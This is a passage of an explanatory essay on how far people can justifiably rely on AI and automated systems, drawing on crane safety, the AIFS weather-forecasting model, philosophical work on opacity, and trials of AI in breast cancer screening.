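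The share of blame also depends on how researchers count. Gharaie, Lingard and Cooke (2015), in *Causes of Fatal Accidents Involving Cranes in the Australian Construction Industry*, allowed each death to have several causes. In the 18 cases with enough detail, site layout or a lack of space contributed to 14 deaths, unsafe actions by workers to 7, and the crane itself to 7, or 39 per cent. The Texas thesis, which put each accident in only one category, attributed 7 per cent to the machine. The Australian sample is small, but it shows why a figure like 92.9 per cent is a poor guide to what would happen if someone automated the operator's job.

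Poor communication was the main cause of 24 of the 115 mobile-crane accidents in California, and overloading was the main cause of 29. For *Critical Risk Factors for Mobile Crane Safety in Hong Kong*, Yuen, Yi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 509 construction workers. Communication during the lift was among the leading risks, along with the operator's awareness of safety and the main contractor's management. This ranking is based on opinions, but it agrees with the accident records.

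The benefit of certification is harder to measure. US crane deaths fell from 93 in 2008 to 39 in 2010, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Crane-related work deaths trended*, but OSHA published its new standard only in August 2010, after a slump in construction. The series ends in 2017, before the federal certification deadline. Wiethorn told Crane Briefing's *The crane doctor is in* that accidents involving operators begin to drop when certification comes in. That is some evidence that certification helps, but other things changed over the same years. The case for certification rests more on what operators need to know than on a clear measurement of its effect.

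### The knowledge worker as crane operator

In a keynote at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Narayanan argued that knowledge workers will increasingly resemble crane or forklift operators, in that the machine does the heavy lifting and the person's job is to operate, understand and control it. The text appears in AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026).

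He thinks this has already happened in software engineering. He divides that work into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering a product that someone can answer for. AI speeds up the second part, which he estimates was perhaps a third of the work to begin with. The other two parts may be growing. Computers have often been called bicycles for the mind, and he hopes AI can be a crane for it.

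According to Async Agile's *The limits of AI in 2025*, Roy Bahat of the venture capital firm Bloomberg Beta sorts AI applications into looms, slide rules and cranes. Looms replace the people who do a job, and slide rules make people more effective at it. Cranes do what no single person could, such as translating on a very large scale or predicting protein structures for researchers. Bahat thinks developers focus too much on looms and slide rules and not enough on cranes.

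The coding assistant that Narayanan would call a crane is a slide rule in Bahat's scheme, since it helps a programmer do the same job better. Narayanan is classifying systems by who has control, and Bahat by how far they go beyond human ability, so an application could be a crane in Bahat's sense with nobody controlling it. Bahat's scheme can also put the same system in different categories for different people. A translation program is a loom to a translator who loses work to it and a crane to a charity that can now publish in eighty languages, though the charity may have nobody who can read most of the results.

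Narayanan's comparison works better as a description of how the work is divided than as a reason to expect the person to stay in control. A crane operator's control depends on several things that AI users often lack.

On firm ground and in calm weather, a crane operator can use the load's weight and distance to predict quite well whether the crane will tip. A user of a language model has no comparable measure for predicting whether an answer will be wrong. Neither the length of a question nor its difficulty for a person shows this, since a model can solve a hard problem and then get an easy one wrong.

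An operator may feel an overloaded crane start to tip and lower the load in time, but the boom can also break without tipping first. That is one reason cranes have load charts and load indicators. A language model's wrong answer can look just like a right one, and the user usually has no instrument to check it against.

The operator's view of the load is a weaker advantage than it seems. Gharaie and colleagues cite research that found "blind lifts", in which the operator cannot fully see the load, on nearly all construction sites. For these lifts, crews post a signaller who can see it. Organisations could likewise assign a second person to watch what an AI system does, with the authority to stop it. That job would be harder than the signaller's, because a beam swinging towards a wall is visible, while a reviewer may have to redo the research to discover that a confidently worded paragraph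 is false.

The skills differ too. A crane operator does not need to be strong or to practise carrying beams, but Narayanan tells people to master a task before they use AI for it, because otherwise they lose what little skill they have. If he is right, knowledge workers have to remain able to do the work themselves in order to supervise the AI.

OSHA forbids a crane operator to leave the controls while a load is hanging, except under strict conditions, including barriers that keep people out of the area below. Narayanan has a similar rule for AI agents. He says that because reliability lags behind capability, an agent can for now have only two of three properties: it can be general-purpose, work where the stakes are high, or run automatically. By that rule, a company that wants a general-purpose agent for high-stakes work has to keep a person at the controls.

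One reader of the talk liked the analogy and pointed out that crane operators have protective equipment, regular training, a licence and a company with an insurance policy. The reader asked whether AI would need the same things, and thought most programming already needed them.

### Is there a load chart for AI?

Some AI systems do come with operating conditions. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a program that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. It was the first such device to give a screening result without a doctor also interpreting the image.

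The FDA allowed the program to be used only for adults with diabetes who had not already been diagnosed with diabetic retinopathy, and only with photographs from one model of camera. The agency also said clinics should not use it to screen certain patients, including people with persistent vision loss and people who had had laser treatment or surgery on the retina. If the photographs were too poor, the program gave no result.

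This resembles a load chart in some useful ways. A nurse can check every condition before using the program, without understanding how it works. The conditions also keep its use close to the circumstances of the trial, which guards against distribution shift. The program gives no result for a bad photograph, rather like a limiter that stops the hoist.

But the FDA's conditions define only where an average error rate applies, whereas a crane operator can check a load chart to see whether a particular lift is within the machine's capacity. In the trial that the FDA reviewed, of 900 patients at 10 primary care clinics, the program correctly identified 87.4 per cent of those who had more than mild disease. It missed about one in eight, though these were patients for whom it was supposed to work, and a crane that dropped that share of the loads on its chart would never be sold.

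The program may still be worth using, since many people with diabetes never have their eyes examined. But the case for relying on it is statistical, so a clinic has to plan for the patients it misses, for instance by screening patients again at regular intervals.

Even this much is hard to provide for a general-purpose model. Developers often publish a model card, a short document describing a model's purpose and test results. In its 2019 card for GPT-2, an early language model, OpenAI said it did not support uses that required the text to be true, because such models do not distinguish fact from fiction. OpenAI was being honest, but this limit ruled out a whole kind of use and gave users no way to tell a safe question from an unsafe one. Later models are far more accurate, but people can ask them almost anything, so their developers cannot list the permitted uses in advance. The FDA could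 be more specific about IDx-DR because the system checks one kind of photograph for one disease.

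## AI weather forecasting: relying on a model whose workings are opaque

A weather model has one narrow job, like the program that screens photographs of the retina, and anyone can check its forecast against the weather within days. This makes forecasting a good case for asking what could justify relying on a system that nobody fully understands. People who use calculators can rely on engineers who understand how they work, but even the engineers who build a learned weather model can't follow how it gets from today's weather to next week's forecast.

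Philosophers call this opacity. Under the standard definition, which Humphreys gave in 2009, a process is opaque to someone who does not know everything about it that bears on whether to believe its results. Often that person could learn the rest. But Humphreys thought some computations were so fast and complex that no human could ever know all the relevant steps, and he called these essentially opaque.

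### From equations to a learned step

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) now forecasts with both physics and machine learning. Both methods start from an estimate of the atmosphere's current state. Observations leave large gaps, so ECMWF combines readings from satellites, weather stations and aircraft with a short forecast it made earlier. ECMWF calls this process data assimilation and its product the analysis (*From observations to forecasts*, 2026). The analysis gives temperature, wind, humidity and other variables at every point of a grid that covers the globe.

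In the physics-based method, a supercomputer starts from the analysis and uses equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture to calculate what the atmosphere will be like a few minutes later. It then repeats the calculation from the result. With steps of seven and a half minutes, which ECMWF has used for its most detailed forecasts, a ten-day forecast takes 1,920 steps. Many clouds and gusts are smaller than a grid square, so modellers add formulas for their average effect.

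ECMWF's Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) starts from the same analysis but uses a rule learned from past weather:

1. Researchers collect decades of past analyses. Most come from ERA5, a reconstruction that ECMWF made by applying data assimilation to old observations.
2. They feed a neural network the state of the atmosphere at two times six hours apart, and it puts out an estimate for six hours later.
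3. A training procedure compares the estimate with the analysis for that time. It then slightly adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to shrink the error, and repeats this a great many times.
4. After training, the weights stay fixed. Given today's analysis, one pass through the network produces the weather six hours ahead. The network then takes its own output as input, and 40 passes make a ten-day forecast.

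The researchers set some rules by hand. *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) describes layers that keep the output within physical bounds, so that the model cannot forecast negative rainfall. It reports that these layers substantially improved the rain forecasts. But nobody writes a rule for how a patch of warm sea leads to a storm three days later, and whatever the network uses instead is spread over millions of weights.

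The way error is measured in training also shapes the forecasts. The developers of the single-forecast version of AIFS trained it to reduce squared error. Suppose the wind in a coastal town is equally likely to be 10 or 40 metres per second, depending on which way a storm turns. A forecast of 40 is exactly right half the time and 30 too high the other half, so its average squared error is 450. A forecast of 25 is always wrong by 15, so its squared error is 225. Training therefore favours a forecast of 25, even though that wind won't occur, and so tends to flatten extremes.

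### What the learned models gain

AIFS went into daily service on 25 February 2025, alongside the physics-based system. According to ECMWF (2025), it outperforms the best physics-based models on many measures, including tropical cyclone tracks, by up to 20 per cent. It also uses about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. Its developers reported in 2024 that a ten-day forecast took about two and a half minutes on a single graphics processor.

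In July 2025 ECMWF added an ensemble to AIFS, a set of 51 slightly different forecasts whose spread shows how uncertain the outlook is. ECMWF says the ensemble produces forecasts more than 10 times faster than the physics-based system. The model is trained using a score for the whole spread of forecasts, which reduces the flattening. A second version of AIFS, released in May 2026, added ECMWF's first learned forecasts of waves and snow cover.

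AIFS can use 1,000 times less energy than the physics-based system while being only 10 times faster. This is because the physics-based system gets its speed from running on many processors at once, all of which draw power. Part of the energy saving also came from AIFS's less detailed early forecasts, which used a grid with points roughly 30 kilometres apart instead of 9.

The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) now runs learned models too. Jacobs reports in *NOAA's new AI weather system promises faster forecasts with less computing power* that one of them makes a 16-day forecast in about 40 minutes, with 0.3 per cent of the computing that NOAA's physics-based model uses. NOAA could therefore make more than 300 of these forecasts with the computing needed for one physics-based forecast. The agency thinks the models may extend the range of its forecasts by 18 to 24 hours.

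Daryl Kleist of NOAA's modelling centre told reporters that the figures for these savings leave out the energy used to train the models. He also said that much of the models' skill comes from training on analyses, most of which came from the older physics-based systems. Forecasters still have to wait for the observations and the analysis, so a faster final stage shortens the whole process by less than the headline figures suggest.

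The gains in speed and scale are clear. Reliability is harder to judge, because the improvement of up to 20 per cent is in average error, and people most need forecasts when the weather is extreme.

### Why a good test record is not enough

In *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, Duede (2022) accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. He asks what justifies this reliance. The obvious answer is that the models have worked so far.

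Duede thinks the general record of deep learning is little evidence of whether a particular model is reliable. Nobody knows how many failed models researchers have thrown away, and those failures wouldn't be evidence against a particular good model anyway. Developers instead look at how a model performs on test data not used in its training. A high score is good evidence that the model will do well on more data of the same kind, but Duede argues that it can't by itself justify believing that the model will be reliable in use.

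Part of his argument is that training can produce many networks with the same test score. Research led by Alexander D'Amour in 2020 found that such networks can behave very differently in use. For example, suppose that two models estimate a storm's peak wind, and that no storm in the archive exceeds 50 metres per second. The models agree on every storm up to that strength, but above it the first model's estimates keep rising while the second's level off at 50. Both get the same score on any test drawn from the archive, but for a storm of 70 metres per second, the first is right and the second is 20 too low.

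Rare events make this worse. Many kinds of data are fat-tailed, meaning extreme values turn up much more often than a bell curve would suggest. A test set may include many strange cases and still miss the next one, because cases can be strange in so many ways. Even without fat tails, archives are short enough to miss rare events. An event with a 1 per cent chance of happening each year in a given place has a 69 per cent chance of being absent from a 37-year record (0.99³⁷).

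If developers could interpret a model's weights as claims about the atmosphere, they could discard the model that levels off. They can print out every weight but can't interpret them this way, so they can't say in advance where the model will stop working. Duede concludes only that scientists need something besides the test record, not that such models are unreliable. He looks for this further support in three familiar places.

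### Instruments, simulations and experts

A Geiger counter is reliable because of a physical process. Radiation knocks an electron loose in a gas, an electric field accelerates the electron so that it frees others, and the device detects the resulting charge. Users don't need to understand this process to rely on the device. Seventeenth-century astronomers could not explain refraction, but they had good reason to rely on their telescopes because light from a planet caused the image. They found by testing where a telescope worked, and the behavior of light made it reliable there. A learned model also runs on physical hardware, but Duede points out that its reliability comes from the function it has learned and that no direct causal link to the world produces its output.

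Theory justifies relying on simulations. Nobody can check every step of a large simulation, but scientists know which equations it solves, why the solution method works and under what conditions. In principle, they could do the calculations by hand. They also know the procedure a learned model follows, in which each layer passes weighted sums to the next, but they do not know what principles that procedure implements or when those principles hold. Techniques for interpreting networks mostly show how changing a particular input would change the output, which is much less informative than a general rule that someone could assess.

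A physics-based weather model fits Duede's account of simulation fairly well, though less neatly than his examples. Modellers tune its cloud formulas to observations, and these can fail in unusual weather too. But the equations for how air moves apply even to a storm stronger than any on record, so forecasters have a reason to expect sensible results there, and they have no comparable reason for AIFS.

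That leaves experts, whom people often believe without checking their work. A physicist may accept a theorem because a respected mathematician proved it and other mathematicians reviewed the proof. Duede argues that this trust is sound only because the proof exists and someone competent can assess it. Even if a neural network had reasons for its outputs, nobody could assess them. Estimating how a network would respond to a different input is also quite different from examining an expert's argument.

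Duede therefore thinks that justified reliance on deep learning belongs to a new category. Given what the models have achieved, he finds it too pessimistic to say that nothing justifies relying on them. He suggests that the justification may come from studying them experimentally, as scientists study nature. He leaves the details to others, so his paper makes a weaker case for this proposal than against the justifications he rejects.

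### Scoring every forecast

Weather forecasting looks like the best case for answering Duede with a track record. ECMWF ran AIFS four times a day from October 2023 until its launch, producing roughly 2,000 global forecasts. For ordinary weather, this is very strong evidence of reliability, drawn from real use as well as from an archive. Duede himself says that opacity stops mattering where people can verify outputs independently.

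The record is much smaller for the worst weather. Only about five tropical cyclones a year worldwide reach Category 5, the top of the scale, with sustained winds of at least 252 kilometres an hour. By the rule of thumb for error-free trials, showing that a model misses fewer than one in ten of them would take about 30 successes in a row, or six years of storms. But ECMWF released three operational versions of AIFS between February 2025 and May 2026. Researchers can test a new version on old storms, though the test is fair only if those storms were not in its training data.

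Verification also comes too late for someone who has to act on the forecast, such as a mayor who must decide tonight whether to evacuate a town. She can check whether another model agrees with AIFS. This is a better check than running AIFS again, but the two forecasts are not fully independent because both start from the same analysis. If the analysis puts a storm in the wrong place, both forecasts are likely to be wrong.

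As the climate warms, a model will be used to forecast some days that are hotter than any in its training data for that place. Because of this distribution shift, excellent average accuracy over past decades is weak evidence of how well the model will forecast those days.

### Storms left out of training

Researchers can test a model on storms that are, in effect, unprecedented by leaving strong storms out of its training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues did this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025). A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but too rare to appear in the training data.

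Researchers trained several versions of FourCastNet, an AI weather model, on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. One version used all the data. For another, they removed every Category 3 to 5 cyclone worldwide. For others, they removed those cyclones from only one ocean basin, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. They then tested all the versions on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

All the versions forecast the world's weather about equally well, but the one trained without strong cyclones could not forecast Category 5 storms accurately. Sun told the University of Chicago's news service that this version always predicted a storm of only about Category 2. Someone who saw only the global scores could not have identified the version that failed.

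This closely matches what Duede warned about, although his equally good models share the same training data and these did not. It is also the kind of experimental study he hoped for, since it found a condition under which the network fails without anyone extracting a rule from it.

The versions trained without strong storms from one basin did better, showing some skill at forecasting Category 5 storms there, apparently because they had learned from similar storms elsewhere. Sun and colleagues found the same pattern in a later study of the record rainfall in Dubai in April 2024. Google DeepMind's GraphCast forecast the rain accurately eight days ahead, although it was twice as heavy as any in the training data for that region. Sun and colleagues attribute this to comparable storms in other parts of the world, and found no evidence that the model had extrapolated from weaker ones. "Outside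 the training data" can therefore mean new to one region, which a model may handle, or stronger than any event in the data from anywhere, which seems much harder.

In *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2025), Zhang, Fischer and colleagues compared ECMWF's physics-based model with three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, on real record-breaking heat, cold and wind. The physics-based model had smaller errors for each type of record at nearly all lead times. The learned models forecast too few records and underestimated how extreme they were, especially when the weather exceeded the old record by a wide margin.

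These studies tested earlier models, not the current AIFS, and learned models can forecast violent storms. In October 2025, Philippe Papin of the US National Hurricane Center noted that about 40 of 50 forecasts from a newer DeepMind model had Hurricane Melissa reaching Category 5. The storm reached that strength before it struck Jamaica. But DeepMind had trained the model on a database of thousands of past cyclones, including many of the strongest, so its success is consistent with what Sun and colleagues found.

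### Justifying reliance from the outside

The philosopher Juan Durán thinks people can justify relying on an opaque system without understanding how it works. In 2018, he and Nico Formanek proposed computational reliabilism, the view that a belief based on a computer's output is justified if the process behind it produces accurate results most of the time and people can give reasons for thinking so. These reasons include testing, checks on whether small changes alter the results, the history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge.

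Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (2025) sorts such reasons into three types of "reliability indicator". The first, technical performance, covers accuracy, error rates and tolerance of change. The second, scientific practice, covers how well the system embodies established concepts and theories. The third is social and includes debate, replication and acceptance or rejection by the people concerned. For AIFS, the indicators would include its daily scores, the physical bounds on its output and scrutiny by outside meteorologists, who can use its forecasts because ECMWF publishes them.

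Durán is closer to Duede here than their labels suggest, since he does not think accuracy alone is enough. He discusses a network that was said to recognise criminals from photographs of their faces with about 95 per cent accuracy. It had no connection to any theory of why people commit crimes, and Durán regards its accuracy as the wrong kind of indicator. But he thinks the right mixture of outside evidence can justify relying on an opaque model, whereas Duede wants a new category for this purpose.

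### Rare but serious errors

Humphreys objected to this approach in 2020, arguing that some errors are too rare to affect the success rate much but bad enough to destroy the case for relying on the system. For example, a model that gets 9,990 days out of 10,000 right is correct 99.9 per cent of the time, but it is useless for storm warnings if the 10 days it gets wrong are the only ones with a violent storm.

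Durán's example is the Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up about 37 seconds after launch in 1996. Its guidance software tried to convert a 64-bit number for horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, but the number exceeded 32,767, the largest value the integer could hold. The engineers had reused the software from Ariane 4, where it had worked properly, but Ariane 5 flew differently.

Durán takes the objection seriously and answers with four conditions. They are meant to tell people when to keep, suspend or revise their belief that a system is reliable:

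- Run the system again under similar conditions. If the same serious error comes back, it was probably not bad luck.
- Treat reliability as limited to particular conditions, and suspend it outside them. A face-recognition program may be reliable until people start wearing masks.
- Give up an indicator when a better one shows that it was misleading.
- Let the people with relevant knowledge debate critical outputs and overrule the other indicators. He gives the case of a woman whom a drug-monitoring program flagged as a likely abuser because her pets' prescriptions were in her name. A check of her medical history would have revealed the mistake.

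The advice to replace a misleading indicator works well for weather models. Sun and colleagues showed that global accuracy can hide a failure on the strongest storms, which gave forecasters good reason to ask for separate scores on those storms. Limiting a claim of reliability to particular conditions is harder. A clinic can see that a patient is wearing a mask, but a forecaster needs a forecast to know that a storm will be exceptionally strong, and the model may get that strength wrong. She needs another source, such as the physics-based model, to recognize when a storm is outside the conditions where AIFS is reliable.

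Durán admits his conditions probably won't cover every case. Nobody could rerun the Ariane launch, and checking every output would defeat the purpose of the system, so he reserves debate for critical cases. He also thinks Humphreys asks too much if a single serious error is always enough to condemn a system. He seems right, since physics-based models miss storms too. But his conditions mostly help people decide what to conclude after a serious error is found. A town in the path of a storm needs someone to have looked for the error beforehand, as researchers did in the experiment with hidden cyclones.

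Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, accept the basic idea of computational reliabilism but object that it leaves out the user. They describe a robot whose screen labels an object "door, 100%". A novice may take this as certain, while someone who knows the system's limits stays cautious. The same output can therefore lead to reliable beliefs in one person and unreliable ones in another. Likewise, a forecaster who knows that a model tends to understate violent storms will read its output differently from someone who sees the same number in a phone app.

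Schmidt and Blatt also argue that the required success rate should rise with the stakes, much as the earlier rule for checking outputs implies. Most users can't judge whether a system meets that rate, so Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to check. The certifiers would need an account of the system's main design choices and known problems, and would have to assess both the software and how people use it. Certification would therefore require some of the transparency that computational reliabilism was meant to make unnecessary.

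### Relying on what nobody can vouch for

*We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* (Koskinen, 2023) starts from scientists' dependence on one another. No member of a large team can check all of its work, so each has to trust colleagues to be honest and careful. Philosophers regard this kind of trust as more than reliance. Peer review and record-keeping reduce the need for it but never remove it, since reviewers also have to be honest.

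Scientists' reliance on instruments used to rest on trust in people. A biologist who doesn't understand her microscope relies on it because she trusts its designers, who do understand it. Koskinen argues that essentially opaque AI doesn't allow this. In her view, scientists can rely on the system but can't trust it, because it can't take responsibility. Its developers can take responsibility for many things, but they can't take fully informed responsibility for how it reaches its results, because they don't know how it does so. She therefore calls scientists' reliance on such AI blind.

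Koskinen illustrates the risk with a small, brightly coloured patch that Tom Brown and colleagues designed in 2018. When the patch appeared in a photograph, image classifiers labelled the picture a toaster, whatever else was in it. A person will notice when a seagull is labelled a toaster, but Koskinen worries about errors that are just as bad and harder to see. Forecasting a moderate storm when a violent one is coming would be an example.

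She thinks Durán and Formanek describe well how scientists use such systems, but objects that they treat trust and reliance as the same thing and don't discuss who is responsible. Durán's later emphasis on debate among experts partly answers this objection, but debating the outputs still doesn't give anyone an understanding of the process.

One reply is that human minds are opaque too, since nobody can trace how an experienced forecaster arrives at a hunch. Koskinen answers that scientists do not accept a hunch as justification. The forecaster has to give grounds that others can assess without knowing what went on in her head. When the only ground for a claim is that an opaque model produced it, others may have no such grounds to assess.

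Koskinen's word "blind" is too strong for everyday forecasts, although she is right that nobody can vouch for the inner workings of AIFS. ECMWF's staff can answer for the training data, the choice of error measure, the tests and the decision to publish. Anyone can compare the forecasts with the weather, which provides the kind of public justification she asks for, although it is better evidence of the model's general reliability than of the accuracy of tonight's forecast. "Blind" fits much better when a storm is stronger than anything in the training data and no other model is available for comparison.

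ECMWF is also experimenting with AI-DOP (Direct Observation Prediction), a system that skips the analysis and learns to forecast directly from observations. The centre has begun running it in real time. This could provide a more independent check, since an error in the analysis would no longer affect every forecast, but it would also remove a stage that people understand. Žliobaitė (2025), in *AI in Science*, argues that when a measuring instrument learns from data, assumptions that scientists used to make openly when interpreting a measurement become part of the instrument, where its users may not be able to see them.

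Neither ECMWF nor NOAA currently plans to abandon physics-based models. ECMWF's *Newsletter No 187* (2026) says the aim is to combine AI with physical modelling, not to replace it. While both kinds of model are running, a forecaster has reason to investigate before a cyclone reaches land if AIFS predicts a much weaker storm than the physics-based model does.

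## AI reading of medical scans: large scale and human checking

A radiologist who clears the mammogram (breast X-ray) of a woman with cancer may not learn of the mistake for two years. Screening programmes need to catch such mistakes sooner, so in much of Europe two radiologists read every mammogram.

Breast screening takes a lot of skilled work to find a few cancers in every thousand women, and radiologists are scarce. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) puts the UK's shortfall at 30 per cent. Hospitals therefore want AI mainly for scale, so that the same radiologists can screen more women without missing more cancers.

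### Where AI fits into breast screening

Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, pooled 13 studies covering about a million examinations. They found programmes using AI in three ways:

- Sorting: the software scores each mammogram for risk, and the score decides how many radiologists read it. In some schemes nobody reads the lowest-risk ones.
- Replacing a reader: the software takes the place of one of the two radiologists. If it disagrees with the other, people usually settle the case, a step called arbitration.
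- Marking: the software highlights suspicious areas, and the radiologist decides what to do about them.

Using AI to sort scans found as many cancers as ordinary double reading and cut initial readings by 44 to 70 per cent. It also reduced recalls, in which a clinic calls a woman back for more tests, by 11 per cent. Using AI to replace a reader also found about as many cancers, but it can shift work to arbitration. In the study by Warren and colleagues, human readings halved while arbitrations rose from 3,449 to 5,283. Using AI to mark scans may increase detection, but the estimate came from only two studies and was very imprecise.

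Most of these studies were simulations on old mammograms. A simulation can show which scans the software would have flagged, but not how a radiologist would behave after seeing the software's score.

### The Swedish trial

The first randomised trial of AI in breast screening was Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence, or MASAI. Between April 2021 and December 2022 it enrolled 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden, nearly all of them aged 40 to 74 and attending routine screening. After each examination, a computer randomly assigned the mammogram to one of two groups. In the comparison group, two radiologists read it without AI. In the other group, a commercial program called Transpara first gave it a risk score from 1 to 10:

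- at 1 to 7, one radiologist read it
- at 8 or 9, one radiologist read it, with the program's marks available
- at 10, two radiologists read it, with the marks available

The radiologists could see the score from the start, but were told to turn on the marks only after examining each mammogram themselves. They were to recall women in the riskiest 1 per cent unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. Each of the sixteen radiologists rolled a die before a session to decide which group's mammograms to read.

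*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the cancers found and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the cancers that appeared later.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
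|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

With AI, the radiologists found 29 per cent more cancers in 44 per cent fewer readings and raised almost the same number of false alarms. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and most of these were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread beyond where they began. The number of low-grade in situ cancers, which often never cause harm, did not rise.

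The radiologists also dismissed most of the scans the program flagged. The program put 7.2 per cent of mammograms in the top risk group, but the radiologists recalled only 2.1 per cent of all the women whose scans it sorted. Even among the roughly 1 per cent it rated riskiest, they recalled fewer than four in ten.

### Cancers that appear between screenings

An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next screening round. Some are visible on the mammogram but missed by the readers, while others grow afterwards. Interval cancers tend to be aggressive, and MASAI's main purpose was to check that AI did not lead to more of them.

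The researchers set out to show that the rate of interval cancers with AI was no more than 20 per cent higher than without it. The rate was 1.55 per thousand women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The top of that interval is below 1.20, so the result met their criterion. But the interval also includes 1, so the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

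Some of the publicity went further. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced fewer missed cancers, and a radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) called the 12 per cent reduction clinically relevant. An expert panel in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* more accurately describes the reduction as nonsignificant.

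The stronger result is for sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening found. Screening with AI found 338 of 420 cancers (80.5 per cent), compared with 262 of 355 (73.8 per cent) without AI. The difference is statistically significant, but sensitivity counts every cancer found, including any that would never have made the woman ill.

The AI group had 76 more cancers at screening but only 11 fewer afterwards. Even at the favourable end of the confidence interval, there would have been only about 33 fewer. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have come to light within two years. Radiologists may have found them usefully early, or some may have been harmless. If early detection is the explanation, the AI group should have fewer cancers in later screening rounds. The trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis, as Sánchez (2026) points out in a review of AI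 and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*

MASAI tested one AI product with one make of X-ray machine in one country, and most of the radiologists were experienced. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that a German study of 463,094 women also found more cancers with AI, 6.7 per thousand compared with 5.7 without it. The German study was not randomised, so the women or the radiologists may have differed in other ways. Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have begun to adopt AI-supported screening.

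### When one model reads everything

Double reading works because the second reader catches some of the cancers the first one misses. It helps less when both readers tend to miss the same cancers.

Suppose 10,000 women have cancer and each of two readers misses 10 per cent of the cases. The first reader misses 1,000. If the second reader's misses are independent of the first's, she misses 10 per cent of those 1,000, so 100 cancers go undetected. If the same model reads every scan twice, it makes the same mistakes both times and misses all 1,000. Most pairs of readers fall in between. For instance, if the second reader misses 40 per cent of the cancers the first missed, the two together miss 400.

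Human readers' errors are not independent either. In the MASAI trial, two radiologists found 73.8 per cent of the known cancers, whereas two readers who each missed 10 per cent independently would have found 99 per cent. Part of the gap comes from cancers that had not developed by the time of the scan, but some tumours are hard for anyone to see.

There is some evidence that AI and radiologists miss different cancers. Sossavi and colleagues cite a Swedish study of 55,581 women in which two radiologists found 4.50 cancers per thousand women, one radiologist with AI found 4.70, and both radiologists with AI found 4.84. The gains are small, but they suggest that a screening programme can replace one of its two radiologists with AI and still benefit from a second opinion.

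Replacing both radiologists with AI would be riskier, even with two products from different companies, because both could make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Elliot Kim and colleagues, examined errors in more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If a question has three wrong options, chance alone would produce a match about a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when their developers and designs differed.

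The 60 per cent figure comes from language models answering questions, so it is weak evidence about mammograms. But it does show that buying from two suppliers does not guarantee independent errors. To check for shared errors, a screening programme would have to run both products on scans of the same cancers and count how many both missed.

As with the program that rejected job applicants, scale also spreads errors, because one badly set threshold affects every clinic that uses the software. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a trial run of Google's mammography system on 9,266 cases at 12 sites in England's National Health Service (NHS), where its results did not affect care. The researchers found a distribution shift and had to recalibrate the threshold, which supports holding such trials before the software is used in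 care.

Sánchez describes a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of US hospitals used before anyone evaluated it independently. Researchers later found that it missed two-thirds of cases and that about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. Doctors see alerts one patient at a time, so none of them was well placed to notice these error rates.

### When the radiologist follows the machine

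People who rely on a machine can also adopt its errors. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram had a suggested rating beside it. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI system, but the researchers had written them. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build the radiologists' confidence. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

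The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figure fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. Many radiologists accepted the suggestion even though they could have read the image themselves, a tendency known as automation bias.

The effect may differ in size in clinics, because nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, far more than in real use, and no patient's health depended on the answers. The tendency may not be limited to advice from machines. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert. Replacing the AI system with a trusted colleague therefore wouldn't solve the problem alone.

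Automation bias can also stop people from looking. Ten NHS readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts while researchers tracked their eyes. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71 per cent unaided to 39 per cent with AI. If those rates applied to the 1,000 cancers that a model misses out of the 10,000 above, a radiologist would find 710 of them unaided but only 390 with AI. These numbers are only illustrative, because the experiment was small and deliberately included many AI errors.

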